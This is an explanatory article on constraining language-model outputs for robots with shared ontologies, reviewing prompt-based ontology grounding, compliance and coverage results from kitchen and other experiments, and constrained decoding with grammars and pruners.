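# Constraining language-model outputs with shared ontologies in robots: what the constraints can and cannot guarantee

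## What is a shared ontology, and why put one between a language model and a robot?

In computer science, an ontology is a formal vocabulary for a domain. It defines classes (kinds of thing), relations between things, and rules for how they may combine. A shared ontology is one that the makers of several robots or programs agree to use. Roboticists built shared ontologies well before language models became useful to them, so that machines from different makers could exchange descriptions of objects, places and tasks. They now also use them to restrict a language model to fixed terms when it describes a scene or proposes actions.

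Robot software is hard to transfer because a program that makes one robot clear a table usually has that robot's arm, sensors and software stack written into it, and often the room as well. *Bridging Bots* (Martorana, Urgese and colleagues, 2025) describes most service robots as preprogrammed combinations of task, environment and hardware that a team cannot easily adapt to another platform. Middleware such as ROS, the open-source Robot Operating System, connects a robot's components. But *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (Martorana, Tiddi and colleagues, 2025) points out that such middleware works at the level of software infrastructure and does not provide a common definition of a task, an action or a capability.

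A second problem is that language models word things inconsistently. Describing a photograph of a kitchen, a model may call the same vessel a cup in one run and a mug in the next, or call the act of lifting it "pick up" or "grasp". Two graphs in *Bridging Bots*, both made from images of the same simulated kitchen, illustrate this. Llama 4 Maverick, asked to describe the room, listed two jars, two boxes, plates, a water bottle and a book. OpenAI's o1, asked to list the actions that would tidy it, named jam, cereal, plates, a water bottle and a pot. Jar1 and Jam may be the same jar, but a program that searches for one name will not find the other. Both models did put all these items in the class Object, because the prompt contained an ontology with that class. A shared ontology can produce this sort of agreement on kinds of things and relations, but it does not fix the names of individual things.

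### What an ontology contains

Gruber (1993), in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications*, defined an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", a phrase roboticists still cite. A conceptualization is a simplified picture of some area, made up of the objects and concepts that someone assumes exist there and the relations among them. Specifying it means writing it down, with a description of each term for human readers and axioms that restrict the term's use. For example, Gruber gives the relation *connects*, for the parts of a device, an axiom that if one thing connects to another, then both are components and neither is a part of the other. A program that receives the claims that a finger connects to a gripper and that the finger is a part of that gripper can detect the contradiction without any other knowledge of grippers.

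To share an ontology, programs must commit to it. In Gruber's account, a program commits if what it accepts and returns is logically consistent with the definitions, whatever representation it uses internally. He compared the definitions to type declarations in a software library, which let a compiler check that one procedure passes another the right kind of data, though data of the right kind can still be wrong. Commitment is therefore "a guarantee of consistency, but not completeness", so a program that commits will not contradict the definitions but may be unable to answer a given question. Gruber also noted that the programmers, rather than the programs, share the meanings, and he called the usefulness of common ontologies a hypothesis. *Ontology (Definition)* (Gruber, 2008), a later encyclopedia entry, lists successful applications in databases and web services but does not list robots.

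An individual is one particular thing, such as the cup on a certain shelf. A fact about an individual is a triple of subject, relation and object, and a set of triples makes a knowledge graph. Logicians divide a knowledge base into two parts. The TBox (terminological box) holds the general knowledge: the classes, relations and rules. The ABox (assertional box) holds the facts about individuals, each of which either puts an individual in a class, C(i), or relates two individuals, R(i, j). *Taxonomy-Agnostic Neurosymbolic Grounding of Robot Kinematics* (Dussard, Clodic and Sarthou, 2026) applies this division to robot bodies. In one of its TBoxes, every Camera is a VisionSensor and every VisionSensor is a Sensor. The ABox for a PR2, a two-armed research robot, would record that a certain part on its right forearm is a camera. Many robots can use the same TBox, but each needs its own ABox, which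 has to be updated as things move.

Most robot ontologies use OWL, a language from the web standards body W3C. A program called a reasoner derives what follows from an OWL ontology and detects contradictions, whereas SHACL, another W3C language, is used to check that a graph has a required structure. Derived facts can far outnumber those entered. In one of the houses used to test a planning system in *OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), reasoning expanded 2,908 triples to 19,394. One rule gives any object the robot carries the robot's own location, so no program has to keep updating a cup's position as the robot moves.

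### A small kitchen

For example, a kitchen ontology could contain three classes of thing, three classes of action and two relations, simplified from the vocabulary in the *Bridging Bots* graphs.

| Term | Kind of term | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Object | class | nothing is both an Object and a Location |
| Appliance | class | nothing is both an Appliance and an Object |
| Location | class | |
| hasLocation | relation | runs from an Object or Appliance to a Location |
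| actsOn | relation | runs from an action to an Object or Appliance |
| PickUp, PutDown | classes of action | act only on an Object |
| Open | class of action | acts only on an Appliance |

All of this is TBox. For a scene in which a cup stands on a shelf and a robot is about to lift it, the ABox could be five triples:

```
cup1     type          Object
shelf1   type          Location
cup1     hasLocation   shelf1
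act1     type          PickUp
act1     actsOn        cup1
```

The first, second and fourth triples assign an individual to a class, and the other two relate individuals to each other. PickUp is a class, and act1 is one occasion of picking something up. Software on a second robot that uses the same TBox can look up where the cup is without any information on how the first robot detected it. If a model wrote that act1 actsOn shelf1, a program could find the mistake from the table alone, since a shelf is a Location and PickUp needs an Object.

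The vocabulary is also too small to express that the fridge is already open or that the robot's hand is full.

### What a model writes and what a planner needs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far, then a sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole output y₁ … yₙ for a prompt x is therefore the product, over all steps t, of p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). If "cup" has a probability of 0.6 at some step and "mug" 0.3, both will probably turn up within a few runs, and whichever is picked affects everything after it. No step checks the text against an ontology or the actual kitchen. Dussard and colleagues encountered this variation when they used models to classify robot parts with obscure names. They ask the same question several times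 and keep the majority answer. If too few answers agree (they give 60% as an example threshold), the case can be referred to a person.

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from one state to another, and it needs its input in a much stricter form. In PDDL, the usual language for planning problems, that input consists of the objects, the initial state, the available actions and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. For the kitchen, picking up might look like this:

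```
PickUp(object, place)
  preconditions:  robot at place; object hasLocation place; hand empty
  effects:        robot holds object; hand not empty;
                  object no longer hasLocation place
```

Given a goal such as "cup1 is on the table" and similar entries for moving and putting down, a planner can work out the order of steps and track what each step changes. The five triples above supply only the objects and part of the initial state. They include nothing about the hand, and a triple containing PickUp does not specify what picking up does.

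According to Nam and colleagues, language models that write action sequences directly often violate preconditions. Models that write the PDDL problem for a planner make different errors. They leave out initial facts, misuse predicates (PDDL's term for relations and properties) or state goals incompletely. An alternative is to fill an ontology first and let ordinary code produce the problem from it. Ruiz-Celada, Molina and colleagues do this in BE-AWARE, a framework described in *Using Ontologies for Adaptive Planning and Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation*. A person writes the actions beforehand, and the software generates the objects, initial state and goal by matching concepts in the ontology to PDDL types and predicates.

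### The main robot ontologies

KnowRob is open-source software for storing a robot's knowledge and reasoning over it, and ontologies are only one part of it. Its developers present it as a common semantic framework for information from many sources, including task descriptions, maps of the surroundings and records of observed actions. Its ontologies come in three layers. The top layer is DUL, a general ontology with concepts such as event and object and relations such as parthood. The KnowRob website notes that DUL has no concepts as specific as fork or dish. The second layer is a domain ontology for everyday activities. The third is for a particular application; it is empty by default, and the KnowRob documentation leaves users to fill it. *Reasoning Systems for Semantic Navigation in Mobile Robots* (2026) describes an ontology of the kind users put there. It covers a household's objects,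 rooms, utilities, characteristics and subjective "meanings", and its relation *contain* records what is in each room and also links a refrigerator's contents to the characteristic "Cold".

KnowRob comes with the domain ontology SOMA (the Socio-physical Model of Activities), which covers everyday manipulation of objects, such as cooking and cleaning. *Foundations of the Socio-physical Model of Activities (SOMA) for Autonomous Robotic Agents* (Beßler, Porzel and colleagues, 2021) builds it around a distinction between what a thing physically is and how people interpret or use it. A hammer used to prop a door open is still a tool, so SOMA gives it the temporary *role* of doorstop rather than classifying hammers as a kind of doorstop. A cup, which is merely an Object in the small kitchen, is in SOMA a container designed to hold liquids, so a program can infer that a cup could store water. Beßler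 and colleagues consider their axioms stronger than those of KnowRob's earlier action model and the IEEE core ontology. They are comparing their own work with its rivals, but the distinction between physical and social context is a real difference.

SOMA has also served as a common vocabulary for recordings. *EASELAN* (2025), a paper on a tool for annotating human activity data, describes how researchers can align and compare logs of robot and human actions, even from different recording tools, because the logs all use SOMA.

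The IEEE, a professional body that sets technical standards, has a family of robot ontology standards numbered 1872. The first, IEEE (2015), contains CORA, a core vocabulary of the most general concepts, relations and axioms in robotics and automation. IEEE (2022) extended the core to autonomous robots, and IEEE (2024) added a standard for representing tasks, for which a practical guide is in preparation. The two later standards are active, but the core standard became "Inactive-Reserved" on 26 March 2026. This is an administrative status that standards usually receive after ten years without a revision, and it implies no technical objection. In September 2025, IEEE approved a project to revise the core standard, but for now the active standard for autonomous robots extends an inactive one. IEEE also approved a project in June 2026 to develop a *Standard for Ontology Reasoning on Multiple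 Robots*, which is not yet a standard.

Dussard and colleagues find that the published IEEE ontologies cover what a robot is conceptually and what goals it can pursue well, but cover its actual hardware poorly. KnowRob and SOMA describe robot bodies in more detail, but somebody has to connect those descriptions by hand to URDF, the common file format for a robot's links and joints. URDF has no terms for what the parts are for.

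OntoBOT, the Ontology for roBOts and acTions, is newer and deliberately small. Martorana, Tiddi and colleagues wanted one model that joins the robot, its environment, its task and its *affordances*, the actions that a thing makes possible for a given agent. They took most of the terms from existing ontologies, including DUL and SOMA, and added three classes and seven relations. In OntoBOT, an action requires certain affordances, an object has affordances, and a robot's capabilities enable them, so a query can determine whether a given robot can carry out a task. Martorana and colleagues present this as an advance on SOMA, which they say often treats affordances as fixed labels on objects. That seems unfair to SOMA, because Beßler and colleagues explicitly reject the idea of an affordance as a quality of one object and model it as a relation among several, each with its own role. OntoBOT does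 add a direct link from an affordance to the software capabilities of a particular robot.

As a test, Martorana and colleagues described two kitchen activities and four robots in OntoBOT's terms and queried the resulting graphs, without running any of the robots. In the results, only TIAGo could prepare breakfast, while both TIAGo and HSR could tidy up afterwards. These answers depend entirely on the capabilities the researchers entered, and a query returns a definite answer even when those are wrong. The paper is inconsistent about one robot, Stretch. It first describes Stretch as able to hold objects and finds no evidence that it can open or close things, but its results list Stretch as able to open and close things and unable to hold them.

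### Two meanings of grounding

The word "grounding" has two meanings in this literature. *Ontology grounding* means giving a model an ontology, or facts stored in the ontology's terms, and tying the model's output to them. *Perceptual grounding* links a symbol to the physical thing it stands for, so that cup1 names one particular cup. Ontology grounding can succeed even when perceptual grounding fails. If the camera software has mislabeled a candle holder as a cup, or if someone has since moved the cup to the sink, the five triples still satisfy every rule in the table.

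Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair*, keep the vocabulary separate from the code that determines which facts hold. Their TBox defines entity types and predicates such as in_region(plate, stove_front). Other code determines whether a plate is in that region by looking up the names relevant to the task and applying numerical thresholds. This code produces one ABox from the predictions of a learned world model (a neural network that forecasts the results of an action) and another from the state of the simulator. The two ABoxes use the same vocabulary but can disagree, so each has a tag showing its source. A separate ABox lists the facts that the task requires, and the system compares it with the predicted or the simulated one to find which condition has failed.

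All of this took place in simulation, where a program can read off the exact position of a plate. Nam and colleagues also assume a fully observable scene and take their facts from benchmark annotations. This is a reasonable way to study planning, but it doesn't test whether a robot could get those facts through perception. In BE-AWARE, a perception module detects objects and their poses and works out their relative positions from the geometry. Where perception is ambiguous or incomplete, a language model adds facts from what the user says. Ruiz-Celada and colleagues still list tests on real robots in everyday tasks as future work.

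### Where a constraint can act

Suppose a model describing the kitchen is about to write `cup1 isOn shelf1`. A person would understand this, but *isOn* is not a term in the ontology, so a program that searches for *hasLocation* will miss the cup. The ontology can prevent this or limit the damage at four points.

The earliest place to apply the constraint is the prompt. In *Bridging Bots*, Martorana and colleagues put the ontology before the task and instruct the model to use only its classes and properties. This makes *hasLocation* more probable and *isOn* less probable, but the model can still output *isOn*.

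In constrained decoding, before the model generates each token, a program blocks every token that would make a permitted output impossible. Once the model has written `cup1`, it can choose only tokens that begin a permitted relation, so it cannot write one that isn't permitted, such as *isOn*.

The third point is the finished output. A validator or a reasoner checks the whole graph and reports any errors. Another part of the system then has to repair the graph, prompt the model again or give up. *Bridging Bots* used SHACL for this, with rules such as one requiring every component in a room to have a location.

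The last component is the planner, which uses the description. In OntoPlan, each ontology class is also a PDDL type and each ontology property is a predicate of the same name, so there is no translation step that could introduce mismatched terms. A planning problem that contained *isOn* would refer to a predicate that does not exist. The planner also enforces rules about change that a vocabulary check does not cover. For example, it will not schedule a PickUp while the hand is full. It also will not break a condition that must hold throughout the plan. For the instruction to open all closed doors except the home office door, Nam and colleagues can turn the exception into a flag that any action violating it would set, and every plan must leave that flag unset.

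## How closely do models follow an ontology given in the prompt?

The prompt is the easiest place to apply an ontology because a developer can change it even when the model runs on another company's servers. In a test in one simulated kitchen, the two best models typically took almost nine in ten of their terms from the ontology, while two others typically took none. Some ways of arranging the same material in the prompt failed completely.

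### Building the prompt

Martorana and colleagues published some of the prompts they used in *Bridging Bots*. The full text of the ontology comes first. Then come the request for a knowledge graph, the robot's task if the graph is to contain actions, and the scene. After that, the researchers order the model to use only classes and properties from the ontology and to invent none. The last part sets the output format: Turtle, a plain-text notation for triples, with no explanations around it. For the small kitchen, a prompt in this style might read:

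```
Ontology:  classes Object, Appliance, Location, PickUp, PutDown, Open
           hasLocation runs from an Object or Appliance to a Location
           actsOn runs from an action to an Object or Appliance
Request:   Write a knowledge graph of the scene and the robot's first action.
Task:      Put the cup in the fridge.
Scene:     A white cup stands on a shelf next to the fridge.
Rules:     Use only the classes and relations above. Do not add any.
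Format:    One triple per line and nothing else.
```

In Turtle, the prefix on a name shows which vocabulary the name comes from. Martorana and colleagues reserve the prefix *ex:* for things that the model has to name itself, such as a particular cup. A program can therefore count the classes and relations that the model invented by looking for that prefix.

A model can ignore a prompt's instructions to follow an ontology. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction and Robust Evidence Retrieval for Indian Knowledge Systems* (2026) enforces its ontology "through instructions and downstream processing", without a constrained decoder, and acknowledges that relations with the wrong direction or target can still get through.

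Even a model that follows the ontology can misdescribe a scene if the ontology lacks a term it needs. The small kitchen ontology has no term for a spill, so the model must either omit a spill or put it in a class where it doesn't belong. *Video2STL* (2026), which turns a video of a person handling objects into formal task specifications for a robot, deals with this by pairing a permitted vocabulary with a separate field for important things the ontology cannot express.

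### From the image to the graph

Martorana and colleagues compared four methods. In the direct method, the model receives the images and the ontology together and writes the triples straight away. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (2025) uses the same method outside robotics, to compare images through their graphs.

In another method, the model first describes the scene in ordinary prose, and a second request, with the ontology in the prompt, converts the description into a graph. A person can read the description, and a model that cannot process images can do the conversion. But the second step uses only the description, so if the description omits a cup in the kitchen, the graph will omit it too unless the model guesses that it is there.

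The remaining two methods also start from a description. One passes it to a ready-made component, the Dynamic Path Extractor, which pulls out chains of entities and relations. The other stores the ontology in a searchable database and retrieves parts of it for each request. Retrieval saves space in the prompt when an ontology is large, but if the search misses the entry for *hasLocation*, the model has to express a location without the ontology's term for it.

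A person can also shorten the ontology by hand. *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning* (2026) keeps seven classes and six of about 40 relations from an ontology of AI risks, and states in the prompt which class each relation may run from and to. *Extracting Semantics* (2026), which fills a robot ontology from URDF files, prompts the model with specific concepts from the ontology, then validates the answers and takes a majority vote. *OntoLogX* (Cotti, Drago and colleagues, 2025), which turns computer security logs into graphs, adds examples instead. For each new log entry, it retrieves graphs of similar earlier entries and shows them to the model along with the ontology.

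### The kitchen experiment

For *Bridging Bots*, Martorana and colleagues took images of one kitchen from several angles in the Webots robot simulator. The task was to find misplaced items and return them to their usual storage places, one small step at a time. They used their own ontology, OntoBOT. Each setup produced an observation graph describing the kitchen and a separate action graph listing the steps of the task. The researchers repeated every setup ten times, in a new session each time so that nothing carried over.

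The study tested five models. Four process images and text in one system: Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano and its larger, slower o1. The fifth combines LLaVA, which processes the images, with Llama 3, which handles the language. The path extractor works only with the Llama-based models, so the study has 18 pairs of model and method.

The two main measures are compliance, the share of classes and relations in a graph that the ontology defines, and coverage, the share of the ontology's classes and relations that the graph uses at least once. Suppose a model answers the prompt above with these six triples:

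```
cup1      type      Object
fridge1   type      Appliance
shelf1    type      Location
cup1      isOn      shelf1
act1      type      PickUp
act1      actsOn    cup1
```

The word *type* belongs to the notation, so it doesn't count. The graph uses four classes, all from the ontology, and two relations, only one of which (*actsOn*) is in the ontology. Compliance is 4/4 = 100% for classes and 1/2 = 50% for relations, or 75% on average. The ontology has six classes and two relations, so coverage is 4/6 = 67% for classes and 1/2 = 50% for relations, or 58% on average.

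Both measures depend only on names. If the model wrote *hasLocation* instead of *isOn*, compliance would rise to 100%. It would stay there even if the last triple became `act1 actsOn shelf1`, which breaks the rule that a PickUp needs an Object, or if the cup were really in the sink. The conformance score in Text2KGBench, a benchmark for extracting triples from text, is similarly narrow. According to *AutoOntic* (2026), it checks whether relation names come from the ontology but not the types of subject and object. Higher coverage is not always better, since a scene with nothing to open gives a model no reason to use *Open*.

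Martorana and colleagues report these medians:

| Model | Median compliance | Median coverage | Methods that failed completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.900 | 0.854 | retrieval |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.857 | 0.750 | path extractor |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.514 | 0.417 | path extractor |
| LLaVA + Llama 3 | 0 | 0 | path extractor, direct from image |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0 | 0 | retrieval |

The difference between o1 and Maverick is not statistically significant (p = 0.271 for compliance). More surprisingly, neither is the difference between Scout, at 0.514, and the older LLaVA combination, at 0 (p = 0.302). The researchers report large variation between runs for both of these models, which explains why a gap of half the scale is not significant. Maverick and o1 also varied, but less. Action graphs scored slightly higher than observation graphs in most cases, so adding a task to the prompt did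 not reduce compliance.

Six of the 18 pairs failed completely. The path extractor ran with all three Llama-based models but never produced a graph containing OntoBOT terms. LLaVA with Llama 3 produced no valid graphs directly from images, and neither GPT model produced any with retrieval. Martorana and colleagues had expected retrieval to help, and they suspect that the software behind each model family handles it differently. If so, the retrieval failures are weak evidence about o1 and GPT-4.1-nano themselves. They do show that a good median doesn't guarantee valid graphs with every method, since o1 has the best median in the table.

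### What the kitchen scores leave open

The experiment had no condition without the ontology. This hardly affects the compliance results, since a model that has never seen OntoBOT could not guess many of its terms and would score close to zero. But without that comparison, the experiment does not show whether the ontology made the descriptions better or worse. A long list of permitted terms might make a model examine the kitchen more systematically, or it might distract the model from what is there.

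The researchers also did not score the graphs against the scene, although the simulator holds the position of every object and could have supplied the right answers. They did not run a robot on the action graphs, and they tested only one task in one kitchen. The 0.900 score therefore measures how closely the graphs follow the ontology's vocabulary, and a graph could reach it while describing the scene incorrectly.

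*Bridging Bots* and the paper that introduces OntoBOT, both from September 2025, may use different versions of the ontology. In the OntoBOT paper, Martorana and colleagues link an action to an affordance with *requiresAffordance* and order actions with *nextAction*. The action graph by o1 printed in *Bridging Bots* uses *isAffordedBy* and *precedes* instead. o1 may have invented these relations, but a difference in versions seems more likely, because the validation rules in *Bridging Bots* also name classes, *Instruction* and *Workflow*, that the OntoBOT paper does not use in its account of tasks. A graph that complies fully with one version could then score lower under the other, which would be a problem for an ontology that several robots are meant to share.

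### Newer models

The models in *Bridging Bots* date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much more capable. In *From USD Scenes to Knowledge Graphs*, Shuai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5-27B on a kitchen scene made by Pixar. Their prompt listed 94 classes from SOMA-HOME, a household extension of SOMA, and the models had to pick the right class for each of 125 objects. If no specific class fitted, the model was supposed to choose a more general one, such as Appliance for a toaster. This is harder than a test of compliance alone, because the class must be correct as well as permitted.

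With descriptive object names such as *CupCBlue_1*, the models chose the correct class 90–96% of the time, compared with 9% for a hand-made dictionary from earlier work and 67% for a program that matched names by similarity of meaning. When Shuai and colleagues abbreviated the names (*cpcbl1* for the blue cup), the models' accuracy fell to 49–89%. With meaningless names such as *obj_042*, it was at most 48%, even though the prompt also gave each object's size, mass, position, neighbors and place in the scene's hierarchy.

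Most of that 48% also came from names. Shuai and colleagues had hidden only the name of the object being classified, so the model could still read the names of its neighbors and its group. When they hid those names too and supplied only the hierarchy, accuracy dropped to 0–6%. With only size and mass, it was 4–17%. The models were therefore classifying labels, and someone had already labeled this scene well. A robot's camera supplies no such labels. The experiment also covers only one scene, with one run per setting, so the variation in its results is unknown.

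Outside robotics, recent pipelines follow their vocabularies closely. *LLM-Assisted Ontology Engineering and Construction of a French Legal Knowledge Graph* (2026) reports that with GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large, nearly all classes matched the ontology and fewer than 20% of triples used a relation missing from it. Scores were lower when the check also required each relation to join the expected classes. Most of the true errors came either from an entity in the wrong class, which also made its relations wrong, or from a relation that itself encoded the wrong type of object. *Wikontic* (2025) reduces the share of triples that do not fit its ontology to 3.5%, but it refines and deduplicates triples in several steps, so the prompt alone does not account for the result.

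### Does the ontology improve the content?

A pipeline can reach perfect compliance by deleting every triple that contains a term outside the ontology. Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues (2026) include this step in the system they describe in *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials*, so they used a more demanding measure, the closeness of each graph to one that experts had approved. They tested 168 combinations of model, prompt and post-processing on 111 passages about radiation damage, with an ontology of 14 classes and 38 properties.

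Their score starts from the edit distance between two graphs, the lowest total cost of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. They divide it by the cost of deleting the model's graph P completely and building the reference graph R from nothing:

NGED(P, R) = GED(P, R) / (GED(P, ∅) + GED(∅, R))

A result of 0 means the graphs are identical. If each graph would take ten edits to build, a threshold of 0.2 allows four edits between them. At that threshold, the best setup without examples in the prompt succeeded on 36.0% of passages, and the best with 15 worked examples succeeded on 67.6%. At the stricter threshold of 0.1, the best results were 15.3% without examples and 45.9% with 15.

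The scores without examples are even weaker than they look. gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b both scored 12.6% (14 of 111 passages) in every setup that gave them the ontology in Turtle and no examples. There are also 14 passages that contain nothing to extract, so a program that always returned an empty graph would presumably get the same score. Both models may therefore have produced nothing usable in these setups. The 15.3% at the strict threshold is only three passages better.

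The format of the ontology also mattered. Without examples in the prompt, models did better at the looser thresholds when Sbodio and colleagues rewrote the ontology in BAML, a compact language for defining data types. When the prompt included examples and gave the ontology in Turtle, detailed instructions worked better than simple ones. Lists of known individuals made little difference in most settings. The metric counts synonyms and correct extra facts as errors, but it applies equally to all the prompts. For developers, the practical lesson is that a model needs examples of the ontology in use as well as the definitions.

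An ontology in the prompt can also make a model write too much. In *OG-NSD*, Skaperdas, Cami and Bassiliades used GPT-4o-mini to draft ontologies from written software requirements and compared the drafts with a reference. A plain prompt at low temperature, a setting that reduces randomness, gave 156 triples, of which 67 matched the reference. With ontology vocabulary and examples in the prompt, the draft had 438 triples but only 69 matched, so precision fell from 0.43 to 0.16. The comparison is loose, because each configuration ran only once and the scoring adds a reasoner's inferences to the draft in some configurations but not in the plain one.

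*OntoMetric* (2025) found a large benefit from giving the model an ontology when extracting entities from documents on companies' environmental and social reporting. In one comparison, extraction without the ontology yielded 23 entities, of which six passed validation, while extraction with it yielded 364, of which 295 passed. Part of this gap follows from the design, because validation required entities to be of the ontology's five types, and the model was not given those types when it worked without the ontology. Even with the ontology, semantic accuracy ranged from 64.8% to 89.9% across five documents.

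### When ontology text helps

The largest comparison with and without an ontology concerns business software. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) reports 1,800 runs of AI agents on 50 tasks from financial technology, insurance, healthcare, and Vietnamese banking and insurance. Tuan was testing a platform he had developed, which supplied the ontologies. Three models did each task three times under each of four conditions: no domain context, eight plain paragraphs drawn from the ontology, the structured ontology, and the structured ontology plus a quality check that graded answers but did not change them.

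The main model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored an average of 0.58 without context, 0.83 with the plain paragraphs, 0.77 with the ontology, and 0.80 with the ontology and the check. Domain knowledge clearly helped this model, but presenting it as an ontology did not help further. The plain text scored higher on average than the ontology, though the two did not differ significantly on any of the four measures. The ontology significantly outperformed plain text only with another model, Gemma 4, and only on how consistently it answered in its assigned business role. The ontology was also 40–60% longer than the plain text, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of structure and length.

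The ontology raised average scores but lowered some individual ones. On a task about handing over work in a "buy now, pay later" business, the score rose from 0.27 to 0.93. On a question about the security levels for payment card data, a public standard that the model already knew well, it fell from 1.00 to 0.42. The average gain was 0.29 in Vietnamese banking and 0.28 in Vietnamese insurance, compared with 0.12 in the three English-language industries. Tuan and Sanyal conclude that ontology text helps most where a model's training covered the subject least. They suspect that on familiar subjects the added text displaces what the model already knows, but they did not test this explanation.

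The gains should be discounted because Tuan and Sanyal derived the correct answers from the same ontologies that they put in the prompt, so a model could score well by repeating what it had just read. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded all the answers, including its own, and no human expert checked the grades. The losses are harder to dismiss, because on those questions the model did worse when the prompt contained the source of the correct answers.

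Newer models do slightly better with an ontology than with retrieved text. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) tested nine of them, including Claude Opus 5.5, and found an average task success of 41.9% with an ontology alone, 3.2 percentage points more than with plain retrieval. Tuan and Sanyal's tasks involve no robots, but the pattern they found suggests that the ontology's exact terms, with a few examples of their use, are probably more useful in a robot's prompt than definitions of familiar objects such as cups and fridges. Models have already learned what those objects are from training, whereas they need the prompt to specify that its ontology uses *hasLocation* and not *isOn*.

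## What can be guaranteed while the model is writing?

Constrained decoding can guarantee that every finished output has a permitted form, which putting the ontology in the prompt cannot. With more computation, it can also enforce rules that depend on what the model wrote earlier, such as the rule that PickUp acts only on an Object. It cannot guarantee that the output is true, and in some experiments it made answers less accurate.

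### The algorithm

Before each token, a program goes through these steps:

1. Take the prefix, which is everything the model has written so far.
2. Find every token after which a permitted output is still possible.
3. Set the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Sample a token, add it to the prefix and start again, until the model produces the token that ends the output.

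Let h be the prompt plus the prefix, p the model's probabilities and A(h) the set of tokens that survive step 2. A token y in A(h) then gets the new probability

q(y | h) = p(y | h) / α(h), where α(h) is the sum of p(a | h) over all tokens a in A(h).

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call α(h) the *feasible mass* in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. When α(h) is close to zero, the model has assigned almost all its probability to tokens that the program then blocks.

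Step 2 is the difficult one. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou et al., 2026) defines a prefix ω as *completable* for a constraint Φ if some string ω′ can be added so that ωω′ satisfies Φ. A monitor is the part of the program that tests whether a prefix is completable. It is sound if every prefix it accepts is completable, and complete if it accepts every completable prefix. An unsound monitor can let the model write a prefix that cannot be continued into a permitted output, and an incomplete one blocks some permitted outputs. Constrained decoding as a whole is sound if every output it returns satisfies Φ. The *ChopChop* algorithm tests the finished string again before returning it, so it stays sound even with an unsound monitor.

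The guarantee covers only finished outputs. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves it for samples that reach the end token, and *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that it does not ensure that the model finishes. If a length limit cuts off the kitchen graph after `act1 actsOn`, the result is a prefix that could be completed into a permitted output, but it is not yet one. A program could keep the complete triples above that line, but it could not determine what the model had left to write.

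### The kitchen as a grammar

Developers usually state the permitted form as a context-free grammar. This is a set of rules for expanding symbols, in which the expansion of a symbol does not depend on the text around it. A grammar for the small kitchen could be:

```
graph   →  triple  |  triple, new line, graph
triple  →  name type class  |  name hasLocation name  |  name actsOn name
class   →  Object | Appliance | Location | PickUp | PutDown | Open
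name    →  letters followed by a number
```

Suppose the model has written `cup1` and a space, and each term is a single token. With invented probabilities, masking works like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| isOn | 0.50 | 0 |
| hasLocation | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| type | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| actsOn | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0 |

The probabilities of the allowed options add up to 0.30 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.40, so the probability of *hasLocation* rises to 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. *isOn*, which was the most probable option before the constraint, is no longer possible. In practice *hasLocation* would probably take several tokens, and the program would have to apply a mask at each one.

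Two systems outside robotics apply this to the terms of a graph. *Graph Queries from Natural Language using Constrained Language Models and Visual Editing* (2025) first finds relations in an ontology that resemble those in the user's question, then adapts its grammar so the model can output only valid types and links. *GraphRAFT* (2025) masks database queries against the labels in a particular knowledge graph, without a grammar.

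### Rules that need memory

In the table above, the grammar still allows *actsOn* after `cup1`, although a cup is not an action. The grammar's rule for a triple does not depend on the class the model gave `cup1` three lines earlier.

| Rule | Can a context-free grammar enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Use only the three relations | yes |
| Write subject, relation and object in that order | yes |
| Put a class after *type* | yes |
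| Use only individuals declared earlier | only if the developer lists the individuals in advance |
| PickUp acts only on an Object | only if that list is sorted by class |

If the developer knows that the scene contains cup1 and shelf1, the grammar can name them and allow *hasLocation* only from cup1 to shelf1. But a model describing a new photograph makes up names as it writes, so the program must record each name and its class.

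ChopChop, the tool by Nagy and colleagues, handles such rules by reasoning about everything that could follow a prefix. The user supplies a grammar and some functions called pruners. From the prefix, the tool builds a compact representation of all the programs the model could still write, even if there are infinitely many. The pruners remove those that break a rule, and if any are left, the tool accepts the prefix. In one example, the model has to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After `1+2`, the tool blocks a plus sign because it would complete the number 2, which is even. It allows another 2, since the model could go on to write `1+221`.

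Nagy and colleagues tested the tool with three models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters. In one test, each model had to rewrite ten short programs as equivalent ones at five temperatures, for 50 runs per model. No run succeeded without constraints or with a grammar alone, but 33 to 43 succeeded with the pruners. Under a similar grammar, one model wrote an English sentence beginning "Here is an equivalent refactored version", which the grammar accepted as a series of function calls. A second test, on 72 tasks in the programming language TypeScript, checked only whether programs compiled, not whether they solved the task. The number that compiled rose from 214–308 of 360 to 274–339 with the pruners.

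For TypeScript, the extra computing time more than doubled the running time. It added 107–173 milliseconds per token with CodeLlama-13B, which takes about 81 milliseconds to produce a token unaided, so their phrase "a very small price to pay" understates it. The TypeScript pruner is also approximate: it keeps every correctly typed program but lets through some prefixes that can't be completed into one. Even with a precise check, a model can make an early mistake that rules out what it needs to write later. If it has declared fridge1 a Location, it can never open the fridge, because *Open* needs an Appliance. Nagy and colleagues saw models in comparable positions produce blank space, comments or deeply nested arithmetic, sometimes until time ran out.

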